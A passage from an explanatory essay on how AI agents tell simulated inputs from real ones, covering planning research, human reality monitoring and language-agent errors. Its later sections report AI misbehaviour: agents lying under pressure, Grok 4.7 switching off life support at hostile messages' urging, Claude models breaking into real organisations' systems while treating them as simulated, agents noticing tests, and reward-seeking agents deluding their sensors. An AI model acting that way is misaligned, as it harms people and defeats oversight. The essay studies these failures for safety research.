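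Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, combined several of these designs. Their agent takes its steps in rounds of 20. The first 19 run in a learned simulator, and the last runs in the real environment. A program called a wrapper stands between the agent and both of them:

```
steps 1 to 19:  run the action in the simulator
                give no reward, and don't end the episode
                return to the real position if the agent asks to,
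                or if it has simulated 5 moves ahead
step 20:        run the action in the world
                pass on the real reward and store the real step
                start the next round from the real result
```

The wrapper therefore prevents simulated actions from reaching the world and simulated successes from ending the task. It stores only real steps, up to 200,000 of them, and the simulator learns only from these.

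The agent's input also distinguishes simulated steps from real ones. It includes the number of the current step, whether the agent has just returned to the real position, and separate descriptions of the real position and the simulated one. The agent's network has one output layer for simulated moves and another for real moves, and the program uses the layer that matches the step.

The wrapper keeps a summary of the rollouts to preserve their conclusions. For each possible first move, the summary lists how many times the agent has tried it and the average and highest returns predicted after it. Suppose the robot in the box puzzle has made its first push, γ is 0.9, and the value estimates are correct. The agent simulates *right*, which leads to a dead end, returns to the real position, and simulates *up*, from which two more moves solve the puzzle. The summary now lists a return of 0 for *right*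 and 0.81 for *up*. These numbers remain when the agent leaves the simulated positions, so the agent can choose *up* on step 20.

Chung and colleagues found that an agent could learn to plan with either these summaries or a memory of its own. Without either, an agent failed to learn because it couldn't recall its earlier rollouts. Discarding simulated scenes is therefore safe only if the agent still has access to their results. The trained agents also learned to return to the real position when a simulated move had caused irreversible damage.

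On Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels within 50 million frames of training, while the same learning algorithm without the simulator solved 56.7%. This comparison measures the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the marks contributed. Rounds of ten steps worked as well as rounds of 20. The design takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to simulate 19 steps even when its next move is obvious.

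Chung and colleagues argue that training Thinker only on real rewards prevents it from exploiting the simulator. This training does remove the incentive that produced the vanishing fireballs in Doom, where the search rewarded survival in the simulator. But a wrong prediction can still lead Thinker to choose a bad move.

### Enforced marks and learned marks

Thinker's wrapper enforces part of the distinction between real and simulated inputs. It sends any move the network chooses on step 7 to the simulator. But the step number is only an input, so the network has to learn what it means.

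The network can also look back over the last 40 steps, only two of which were real. The wrapper can't stop it from treating a remembered prediction as a real result. Training discourages such confusion because it leads to worse moves and lower rewards, but this works only for the kinds of confusion that occur during training.

A language model that uses software tools can also have both kinds of mark. The surrounding program can send each simulated command to a duplicate folder and keep a task open until a separate check has read the real files. Both safeguards work regardless of what the model has learned. But if the model writes "the tests passed" after a simulated run and rereads that sentence an hour later, it may mistake it for a report of a real run.

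Designers should enforce the mark on simulated inputs wherever information passes through ordinary software, such as when the agent runs commands, saves records or closes tasks. For the model's own reasoning, they have to rely on learned marks because a program can't easily check how the model uses each sentence.

### The case for one shared format

Separating simulated inputs from real ones can also make the simulations less useful. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why with the example of someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through a door. The brain already has detailed knowledge of how objects look and move. If a separate system for imagination held a copy of that knowledge, nobody would confuse imagining with seeing, but the copy would take up a lot of the brain. Copying only the scene wouldn't be enough to work out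 whether the couch fits, just as a photograph of a video game isn't enough to work out what happens next.

The remaining option is to run the imagined couch through the system that perceives real ones. The predictions can then use everything the system has learned from perception, but activity in the system no longer shows whether the couch is really there. Grush (1998), in *Perception, imagery, and the sensorimotor loop*, had similarly proposed that an internal model of a person's surroundings produces mental images when it runs by itself and interprets sensory input when it runs together with the senses.

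*Representing Problems (and Plans) Using Imagery* (Wintermute, 2009) describes an agent that stacks blocks on two pegs so close together that large blocks may collide. An ordinary move between the pegs carries a penalty of 1, and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. Before a risky move, the agent shifts the block in an internal geometric model and examines the model with the same high-level perception routines that it uses on the real scene. The routines' output has the same form in both cases, "just possibly annotated as real or imagined", so the agent needs no separate routines to recognise an imagined collision.

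In the box puzzle, real and simulated percepts share a format, so a checker trained to recognise a trapped box in real percepts also works on simulated ones, and the planner can compare a predicted position directly with the real one.

The argument about wasted resources is weaker for computers, because a program can copy a trained network quickly and with little computation. A designer could give simulated percepts their own channel, start it with a copy of the network trained on real percepts, and update the copy whenever the original improves. A designer can also mark simulated inputs that share a format with real ones. Thinker's network, for example, receives the same kind of latent state for real and simulated positions, along with the step number.

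Sometimes the mark needs to apply to only part of a percept. Van Leeuwen argues that people often imagine objects within a scene that they otherwise see as it is. A robot might similarly draw a predicted box onto a real camera image. The mark would then have to apply to the box alone, because the rest of the image, such as the walls, would be real.

### How people tell imagination from reality

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye studied *reality monitoring*, the ability to distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) contrasts it with reality testing, which concerns what a person is perceiving now. According to *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail than memories of imagined events, which contain more about the mental work that produced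 them. Someone who remembers the effort of picturing a dog can infer that the dog was imaginary.

These cues can mislead. In *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, 16 people read the names of objects and pictured each one, then saw photographs of half of them. Later, in a brain scanner, they read the names again and said whether they had seen a photograph of each object. Visual areas were more active when they believed they had seen one, whether or not they were right.

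Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested how people tell real patterns from imagined ones during perception. People watched flickering noise on a screen, imagined a tilted pattern of stripes, and rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, a real pattern gradually appeared until it was just about visible. The participants then said whether a real pattern had been on the screen. Each person answered this question only once, because people who know a real pattern may appear start looking for it.

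Of the 272 people in the final sample, 41% judged the pattern real when it matched what they were imagining, and 25% when it was at right angles to the imagined one. Among those with matching images, people who judged the pattern real rated their imagery at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for the others. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds the imagined and perceived signals together and judges the total real if it crosses a threshold. In their model, the threshold is 2.5, so an imagined pattern with a strength of 2 and a real one with a strength of 1 would cross it when added together, at 3, but not separately.

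In that experiment, "real" was the right answer. In a second experiment, no pattern ever appeared. Dijkstra and Fleming recruited people until 40 had reported one, which took 339 usable participants. Those 40 had rated their imagery as more vivid than the rest had (2.80 compared with 2.29).

The gap between 41% and 25% may be partly due to how Dijkstra and Fleming selected their sample. They excluded 128 of the 400 people recruited, including 36 who reported a pattern with the wrong tilt. When the two patterns were at right angles, anyone who took the imagined one for real would have reported the wrong tilt and been excluded, even though such reports would still be cases of mistaking imagination for reality. Earlier work also suggests that people make this mistake. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) found in three experiments that people were more likely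 to report a faint pattern while they imagined the same one.

In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues looked for the combined signal in the brain. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination from reality* (2025) describes the experiment. In a scanner, 26 people looked for diagonal lines in noise while imagining lines in the same direction or at right angles. Real lines were present half the time. People reported real lines more often when they imagined matching ones, even when the screen showed only noise.

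Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps people recognise objects, predicted whether they would judge the lines real. It did so whether the activity came from seeing or from imagining. Activity in another region, the anterior insula, rose along with it, and the researchers suggest this region may read out the signal. The scans recorded activity without altering it, so they can't show that the activity causes the judgement. The lines were also much simpler than what people normally see or imagine.

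Signal strength is probably not the only cue. *Imagery* (2026) points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and that they can often move an image at will, which they can't do with reality. Control is an imperfect cue, though, since some images come to mind involuntarily. Researchers disagree about whether the brain has a dedicated signal for reality or relies mainly on vividness (Dijkstra, Morales and Peters). *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) suggests that confidence doesn't solve the problem.

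These findings suggest that an agent shouldn't rely on the quality of a percept to tell whether it is simulated. A check for blurred images might work with a poor simulator, but it would fail as the simulator improved. The comparison with people is limited, because a program can record the source of an input when it creates it, while people seem to work out the source largely from the experience itself. A simulated percept also doesn't have to be fainter than a real one. In the box puzzle, the position (4,2) looks the same from either source. A language model is more like a person when a summary has dropped the labels, because it then has to judge the source from the content alone.

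### Tags on suppositions

An agent also has to keep track of conclusions that are true only under certain conditions. Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Consider the Source*, argue that human intelligence depends on mental tags that limit where a piece of information applies. A hunter may know that beetles suitable for arrow poison live near one particular camp. Without a tag limiting it to that camp, the knowledge would mislead him elsewhere, and so would anything he inferred from it. They compare this to a wrong entry in a running total, which makes every later total wrong.

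In their account, a supposition opens a separate level of thought, and people draw inferences within a level but not between levels. Othello can suppose that his wife has been unfaithful with Cassio and infer that Cassio has betrayed him. The inference is harmless as long as it stays inside the supposition. In the box puzzle, "the box is at (2,2)" and "the box is at (4,2)" don't contradict each other if the second holds only on the supposition that the robot has moved right twice.

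If the supposition turns out to be true, its conclusions become facts. Cosmides and Tooby call this *discharging* the supposition and point out that a person can do it by acting. Their example is a hunter who wants to catch a monkey in a tree. If he climbs the trunk, the monkey will escape along a branch to the next tree. If he comes across the branch, it will escape down the trunk. He then supposes that he breaks the branch before climbing, and finds that the monkey would have no way out. To turn this into a plan, he only has to make the suppositions true in the same order.

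A robot's actions can fail, so it should wait for a real percept before it discharges a supposition. On a slippery floor where *right* works only 70% of the time, the robot can't conclude that it has moved just because it sent the command. Once a percept shows the robot at (2,2) and the box at (3,2), the warning about another push applies to the robot's actual situation.

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that minds treat unmarked information as true by default, because marking every true item would take a lot of work. A program with this default will treat a prediction that loses its mark as fact. Marking takes little computation in software, so a designer can reverse the default by marking every real input on arrival and treating anything unmarked as unconfirmed. The agent may then ignore a real input whose mark is missing.

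Cosmides and Tooby's account is a theory of what a planning mind needs, and it doesn't establish that the brain stores tags in this form. Engineers can still use it, because a planning program also needs a record of where its conclusions apply.

### Three tests of a source mark

A tester can check an agent's source marks in the box puzzle, starting with the robot at (1,2) and the box at (2,2):

1. Inject a false simulated success. Make the simulator report that *right, right* puts the box on the target, with a reward of 1. The agent may choose this plan, but it shouldn't report the task as done or change its record of where the real box is. If it replans after each move, it should make the first push, look at the real result and plan again from there.
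2. Interrupt a rollout. Stop the program after it has simulated *right, right* and recorded that the second push is fatal, then restart it. The robot shouldn't have moved, and the agent should still have the box at (2,2). It should also still have the warning, including the condition that the robot is at (2,2) and the box at (3,2).
3. Ask for the source of a stored fact. For "the box is at (2,2)", the agent should name the real percept that showed this. For "the second push is fatal", it should name the simulation and its starting position. The tester should compare both answers with the program's log, because a language model can invent a plausible source.

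## When simulated inputs are taken for real

Suppose an agent faces a closed door and thinks there is a 50% chance it is unlocked. An unlocked door sometimes sticks, so it opens with probability 0.9 when the agent pushes. The lock is worn, so a locked door still opens with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the door open multiplies the odds that it is unlocked by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, so the agent should now be 90% sure.

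If the agent only imagines pushing the door and imagines it opening, it should stay at 50%. Whether the real door opens depends partly on its lock. Whether the simulated door opens depends on the agent's beliefs and a random number, and the lock affects neither. An agent that mistakes imagined openings for observations multiplies the odds by 9 each time:

| What the agent has to go on | Correct belief that the door is unlocked | Belief if imagined openings count |
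|---|---|---|
| One real opening | 90% | 90% |
| One imagined opening | 50% | 90% |
| Two imagined openings | 50% | 99% |

The mistake also reinforces itself. When the agent is 50% confident that the door is unlocked, the simulated door opens half the time. At 90% confidence, it opens 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so another imagined opening becomes more likely and seems to confirm the first. If the agent keeps updating on both imagined openings and imagined failures, it is equally likely to end up almost certain that the door is unlocked or almost certain that it is locked, regardless of whether the real door is locked. A planner that remembers only its successful rollouts will become certain that the door is unlocked.

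The agent can still use simulation to work out what follows from its beliefs, or to help interpret a real percept, as Cicerobot did. But it can only get new information about the lock from the real door.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent can make the same mistake with its actions. A *sequence model* is a network that learns to predict the next item in logs of percepts and actions. It can serve as an agent if a program carries out the actions it predicts. Suppose the logs come from a caretaker who knows which doors are locked, and they record his actions but not this knowledge. He pushes 95% of the unlocked doors and 5% of the locked ones, and uses his key on the rest.

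When the model reads that the caretaker pushed a door, it can correctly infer that the door was probably unlocked. When the model generates the push itself, it has only guessed, and the push says nothing about the lock. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call it a delusion when an agent draws the inference anyway. They argue that the agent has to treat each action it generates as an *intervention*, meaning that the agent set the action itself, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. For a hidden fact θ, an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are:

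Action as evidence: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) marks an action as an intervention. The only difference is the factor p(a | θ), the probability that the caretaker would have chosen this action if θ were true. The last factor stays in both formulas, because the result of an action is real evidence whoever chose the action. With the door from before, the agent's belief that it is unlocked changes as follows:

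| Event | Action as evidence | Action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 50% | 50% |
| The agent chooses to push | 95% | 50% |
| The door stays shut | 68% | 10% |
| The agent pushes again, and the door stays shut | 82% | 1% |

The deluded agent becomes more confident with every failed push, because deciding to push multiplies the odds by 19 and the failure then divides them by only 9.

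To train a model that doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about a hidden fact, Ortega and colleagues let it learn about observations from what happened, and about actions from an expert who knows the fact and shows what the right action would have been. The expert must be available during training. If the logs contain everything that influenced the expert's choices, treating actions as evidence does no harm, and Ortega and colleagues think many practical applications may not suffer much from the problem.

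### Agents built from predictors

A language model that has learned from human writing is in a similar position, because the writers knew things they didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text the model continues from. In human writing, a sentence that names an author is good evidence of who the author is, so the model goes on as if Maxwell wrote the paper. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the model is predicting its training data correctly.

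One remedy is to train the model further on its own actions and their real results. One test of this used a padlock with 15 switches, where a player flips one switch at a time. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five were chosen at random each time. A small model learned from records of experts who always knew the whole code. In these records, the lock was always open by the time the expert finished flipping switches, so the model learned to expect success after its own guesses too.

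Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on games it had played itself, with the failed ones labelled as failures. The error in its predictions of success, measured against the true probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed (16.3% before, 17.1% after). The extra training couldn't reveal five random switches. It mainly stopped the model from predicting success that it hadn't achieved.

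They also describe a related error, *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which an agent wrongly predicts its own future actions. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. A model is trained on players who pick at random, then chooses its own cards by predicting what a winner would have picked. One in eight random players wins with three diamonds, while one in four wins after starting with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. After a first diamond, the model would always pick two more and win, but its first choice is based on random players, who would probably not.

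Retraining the model on its own winning games also corrects this. Its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games this process approaches the best possible policy if the original policy gave every action some chance. When a model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

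These were tiny models in simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work. They point out that developers already train assistants on the assistants' own outputs, which may be one reason assistants act more competently than the raw predictors they come from. The remedy depends on real results, however. If the padlock model had judged its own games, it would have labelled most failures as successes, and retraining would have strengthened the delusion.

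### False states in language agents

Language agents often write down what they expect an action to achieve, and may later treat that expectation as a fact. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) describe an agent that tries to open a door, predicts that it has opened, and then tries to enter the next room while the door is still shut. Even after this fails, the agent may keep relying on its prediction.

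Song and Cai studied this in tasks made up of linked items, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed. At every step, the agent chose an action and predicted the new statuses. The *hallucinated-state rate* is the share of these predictions that were wrong. To lower it, they added a small network, trained on real transitions, that also predicted the new statuses. A program then compared the items that each predicted would change. If the agent predicted changes to A and B while the network predicted changes to B and C, they agreed on one item out of three. When agreement was low, the agent received the network's prediction and could revise its own or choose another action.

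In live tests with GPT-4o-mini, using the network cut the hallucinated-state rate from 17.6% to 3.5% and took about 20% more tokens. The agent completed every task with or without the network, so its wrong predictions did no visible harm. This is probably because the agent received the true state before each step and could drop a wrong prediction at once. The rate therefore measures how often the agent predicted badly, not how often it took a prediction for a fact. The perfect success rate may also depend on which episodes Song and Cai counted, since elsewhere they report 75.5% for the same model without the network and 79.5% with it.

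The largest gains, such as a rise in success from 67% to 84%, come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, including how it responds to corrections, so they partly reflect what the researchers built into the program. In another live test, where the agent had to follow links through a database of facts, the network raised success from 83% to 87%, but 80% of the state predictions were still wrong.

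In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether agents act on things that never happened. They ran agents on websites, office software and programming tasks, and looked for points where the agents tended to go wrong. They froze the record just before each point and asked a range of language models for the next action.

In one case, the agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but the attempt failed and the screen still showed the chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumed the attempt had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. In situations like this, where the screen didn't show the expected change, the models acted on something untrue in 21–56% of cases. Across all situations, the rate was 29–44% for the models that could process every record. Some agents clicked buttons that weren't there. Others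 made up a reply when a colleague didn't answer, and carried on.

These figures don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues chose points where agents had failed. Another language model, o4-mini, did the scoring, and its scores matched people's in 76% of 160 sampled cases. The tested models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, in the password case, the agent predicted a result, mistook the prediction for the real result, and acted on it. A source mark should prevent this.

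Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for conversation causes the problem, because it rewards plausible answers even when information is missing. Training on logs may also contribute, because a model that has written a command may continue by writing its result. The surrounding program can prevent this by stopping the model at the end of the command and inserting the real result, but that wouldn't have prevented the password error, because the agent assumed the result in its reasoning.

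### Recovering from a false result

If a false result gets into an agent's record, the agent may still correct it later. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how often this happens. The researchers took successful runs in which agents had answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. They altered one important tool output in each run, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally.

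They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. In roughly five out of eight of those recoveries (54.8% of judged runs), it never mentioned that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when it was wrong and well written.

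The false input in this experiment came from a tool the agents had reason to trust, not from their own simulations, so the results concern recovery from false information rather than confusion between simulated and real inputs. Recovery from an imagined result could well be harder, because such a result is likely to be well written and tends to fit the beliefs it came from, whereas an altered tool output may clash with what the agent already believes. A right answer also doesn't prove that the agent revised its beliefs, because the model may have learned the answer to a HotpotQA question in training.

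Recovering without saying so is good enough for someone who only wants the answer, but if the agent keeps a memory, the false result may stay there and mislead it in the next task.

### Wishful thinking

A planner has to favour simulated outcomes that look good, or it couldn't choose between plans. But if a good simulated outcome is itself rewarding, the agent could stop acting and simulate good ones instead. In the box puzzle, it would keep replaying the solution while the robot stayed at (1,2).

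Steven Byrnes, who writes about how brain-like AI might work, discusses the human version of this problem in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023). Someone who believed whatever was pleasant would spend all day opening an empty wallet, each time expecting to find it full of cash. Byrnes argues that people don't do this because the brain learns its beliefs and its choices from different signals. Errors in predicting sensory input update its model of the world, while rewards train its choices. Seeing that the wallet is empty therefore corrects the belief, even if the person badly wants the money.

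This protection is incomplete, because people's choices affect what their senses receive. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists are violent. He couldn't just decide to believe it, but he could search for news about violent socialists and read the top 50 stories. His model of the world would then learn from them in the normal way, and he would come to believe what he had wanted to.

Desires also affect which plans people examine. Byrnes suggests that a person working out how to open a coconut holds on to the thought "and then the coconut is open" and looks for a plausible way to get there. The appeal of the ending keeps the search going. Looking for ways one's own design might fail means holding on to an unpleasant ending, so people tend to give up early. This is why organisations often give the job to a separate "red team" that wants to find flaws. Anxious worrying is an exception,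 which Byrnes attributes to involuntary attention. A worried parent can't stop thinking about the danger, much as people can't ignore an itch.

People are much better at avoiding wishful thinking when mistakes have quick consequences. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* also stresses feedback, but it starts from planning and proposes that the mind treats beliefs as if they were actions that lead towards a goal. When an action in a risky series fails, the person notices and can try something else, but someone who adopts a risky series of beliefs usually gets no such warning. If five independent beliefs each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 8%.

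Byrnes explains why pleasant simulations don't automatically become beliefs, but says less about why an agent wouldn't just keep simulating them. For an artificial agent, the answer depends on which choices the rewards train. Dreamer learns from simulated rewards, but they reinforce only its moves in the game, because its policy doesn't choose when to simulate.

The danger arises when the agent itself chooses whether to simulate. If solving the box puzzle earned a reward of 1 even in simulation, a robot that solved the real puzzle once would earn 1, while one that simulated the solution a hundred times would earn 100. Thinker avoids this by giving no reward for simulated steps, and Hamrick and colleagues' spaceship agent avoids it by receiving a penalty for each simulation. Simulating then increases the agent's total reward only if it improves what the agent does in the world.

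These designs don't close the gap that Byrnes describes. A planner that chooses its own tests can leave out conditions where its preferred plan would fail. Each rollout may be accurate and correctly marked as simulated, but together they make the plan look more reliable than it is. This differs from simulator exploitation, which requires an error in the simulator. A designer can reduce the problem by having a separate checker choose the test cases, as in counterexample-guided synthesis.

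Byrnes guesses that any highly capable AI that can direct its own thinking will be somewhat prone to this. He also expects a smart enough AI to see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct for this tendency. He offers arguments for both views but no experiments.

### The delusion box

An agent can also produce the percepts it wants by interfering with its sensors. The robot in the box puzzle could tape a photograph of the solved puzzle over its camera. The picture would then come through the camera rather than from the robot's imagination, so a source mark wouldn't help.

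Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism of this kind a *delusion box*. It sits between the world and the agent:

o = d(a, o_e)

Here o_e is what the world sends, o is what the agent receives, and d is a program that the agent can rewrite as part of its action a. At first, d passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked what four idealised agents would do, each with unlimited computing power and a different aim:

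| The agent's aim | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Receive reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Reach a goal defined by its percepts | Produces percepts that satisfy the goal |
| Predict its percepts correctly | Produces percepts that are easy to predict |
| Learn about its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the world |

The reward-seeking agent isn't certain at first that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it can earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), which assumes the agent earns the maximum if no box exists. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67% for an average reward of 0.5 and about 91% for 0.9, so an agent that already does well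 needs to be surer that the box exists.

This agent correctly predicts that the box will raise its reward, and it can leave its other percepts intact, so it isn't confused about anything. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's program. Under certain conditions, the reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, because it must stay intact to keep collecting its reward. Their arguments are informal and concern agents that nobody could build. They show which incentives a goal creates, but a real system may never discover such a box.

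Bill Hibbard replies that a designer should define an agent's goal over the world as the agent models it, not over its percepts. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he notes that he had earlier given examples of such agents that don't choose to deceive themselves. In the box puzzle, the goal would be for the box itself to be on the target. The robot can predict that a photograph would change the camera image but leave the box at (2,2), so the photograph has no value to it. Hibbard says he avoids becoming a drug addict in the same way. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would stop him from caring about his health and his wife, and he judges that future by what he cares about now.

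The approach works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard accepts this, but adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-deception. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for large errors, but a small error could still matter if it concerns the sensors. A simulator that learned only from camera images might not distinguish between moving the box and covering the lens with the photograph, so the photograph would look like a solution to the agent.

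The designer also has to locate the goal within the model. This is easy when the simulator stores the box's position as two numbers, but difficult when the position is spread across a latent state. A simulator like MuZero's, which learns to predict only rewards, values and moves, may not represent the box at all.

Defining the goal this way also makes source marks more important, because the agent now checks its model of the world to see whether it is done. If it records an imagined final push there as fact, the robot stops with the real box still at (2,2).

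## When real inputs are taken for simulated ones

An agent that mistakes its real surroundings for a test or a simulation may take an action it would otherwise refuse. A pilot who mistook a real aircraft for a flight simulator could likewise practise a crash landing and kill everyone on board. In the box puzzle, the robot might make the fatal second push to see what happens, expecting somebody to reset the room.

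An agent that takes the real room for a simulated one can still be right about where the box is and wrong only about the consequences of a mistake, whereas an agent that takes a simulated percept for a real one has a false belief about the box's location.

### Why a source mark isn't enough

An agent may think its actions have no real effect in three quite different settings:

| Setting | Where the action takes effect | How the agent could know |
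|---|---|---|
| The agent's own rollout | In its own simulator | Its software marks the results |
| An outside simulator, such as a copy of a website | In a system that other people run | Those people tell it, or it guesses from cues |
| A test that somebody has connected to real systems by mistake | Partly in the world | Perhaps only from cues, because the people running the test are mistaken too |

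A source mark can identify only the agent's own rollouts as simulated, because the agent's software starts them and can label their output. Percepts from an outside simulator arrive through the same camera or tool connection as real ones. Kwon and colleagues tested a driving agent whose world was the CARLA simulator, so the correct source mark for CARLA's images would have been "world".

### What agents say about being tested

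Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search it for signs that a model suspects a test, but it is hard to decide which remarks count. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) ran agents in a simulated company where every employee has an AI assistant. Each agent acted as one of these assistants, handling an employee's messages and calendar and helping to divide up the work. An agent that writes "I'm event-driven" is therefore describing its role correctly and may not suspect a test.

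Taraz and colleagues used another language model to classify the remarks in three stages:

1. Flag each agent whose reasoning seems to treat the world as constructed.
2. List the sentences responsible and sort them by subject: that this is a test, what the test is for, how the environment runs, or whether the people are real.
3. Reread each sentence in context and drop those that are true within the fiction.

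The last stage removed most of the list. Of 3,768 sentences, only 1,417 (38%) really treated the world as constructed.

The agents ran on seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with 50 agents per model. Overall, 26% suspected that somebody had constructed the situation, the people or the data. Another 11% noticed only that the environment was simulated, usually because the clock moved forward each time they used a tool. The models differed so much that the average means little:

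| Model | Suspected a constructed situation | Noticed only a simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 2% | 6% |

Small technical flaws also revealed the simulation in a very different experiment. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) put language models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. The agents later received messages meant to talk them out of protecting the crew. In early runs, the agents noticed initial equipment readings of zero, timestamps that counted up from zero, placeholder names for the crew, and two readings with identical timestamps. One agent identified the simulator software from its sensor names.

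Habdank corrected these flaws, and the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their written reports. Across 672 episodes, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three reports, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of them. Such words were more common in the reasoning that some models recorded alongside their reports. Before the messages began, Grok 4.7 used one in its reasoning in 75% of episodes, Grok 4.6 in 8%, and the three versions of GPT-6 in 3% to 34%.

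An agent's silence in its reports therefore doesn't show that it believes the setting is real. Habdank had no recorded reasoning from GPT-5.6 or the two Claude models in the analysis, so this experiment can't show what they suspected.

Counting words is also a crude measure. Habdank points out that an agent may use "simulation" when it reasons about the habitat as a modelled system, or may recognise a simulation without naming it. The three-stage method deals with the false alarms but can't detect a suspicion that the agent never writes down.

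A probe of the model's internal activity might find unspoken suspicions, but neither study used one. Such a probe would need careful checking, because if researchers trained it on examples of tests and of ordinary use, it might learn to tell the two kinds of text apart even if the model itself inferred nothing from the difference.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

In the simulated company, two of the agents in each run had a private reason for avoiding a task, and other agents pressed them to explain. Of those that suspected the situation was constructed, 83% (34 of 41) made false or misleading claims, compared with 74% (66 of 89) of those that showed no awareness of this. Of the 41 suspicious agents, 31 ran on the two DeepSeek models, which explains most of the gap.

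Taraz and colleagues conclude that suspicion has no large effect on deception, but their counts only partly support this. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 points less deception to 23 points more, so a large gain in honesty is unlikely, but a substantial loss is possible. They also tested only one scenario and did not assign suspicion at random.

In the lunar habitat, the authority of the messages mattered more than whether the agent had called the setting a simulation. When the system prompt instructed Grok 4.7 to treat the messages as its own assignment, it switched off life support in all six episodes, having already referred to a simulation in five of them. Grok also referred to a simulation in five of six episodes when the system prompt presented the same messages as coming from a peer, but it never switched anything off. With so few episodes, the experiment could easily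 have missed a smaller effect of suspecting a simulation.

The agents in both experiments were right to suspect a simulation, so the results can't show what an agent does when it mistakes a real setting for a test.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Several incidents in 2026 provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in all. The tests asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

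According to Anthropic, the models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise. They behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the organisation was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real organisation must be part of the exercise.
- *Claude Mythos 5* noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if it was on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation, and went ahead.
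- *An unreleased research model* treated its targets as simulated for most of its run. It then noticed that the system it had entered had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model mistaking real inputs for simulated ones. One reason it gave was that the systems showed the year as 2026, which it considered proof of a staged environment, although 2026 was the correct year. A real system would almost certainly show the correct year, so seeing it can't make a simulation more likely. A model whose training data end earlier may find the current date strange, although Anthropic doesn't say that this was the reason. Mythos 5 also failed to recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and it explained later signs of real activity as scripted parts of the test.

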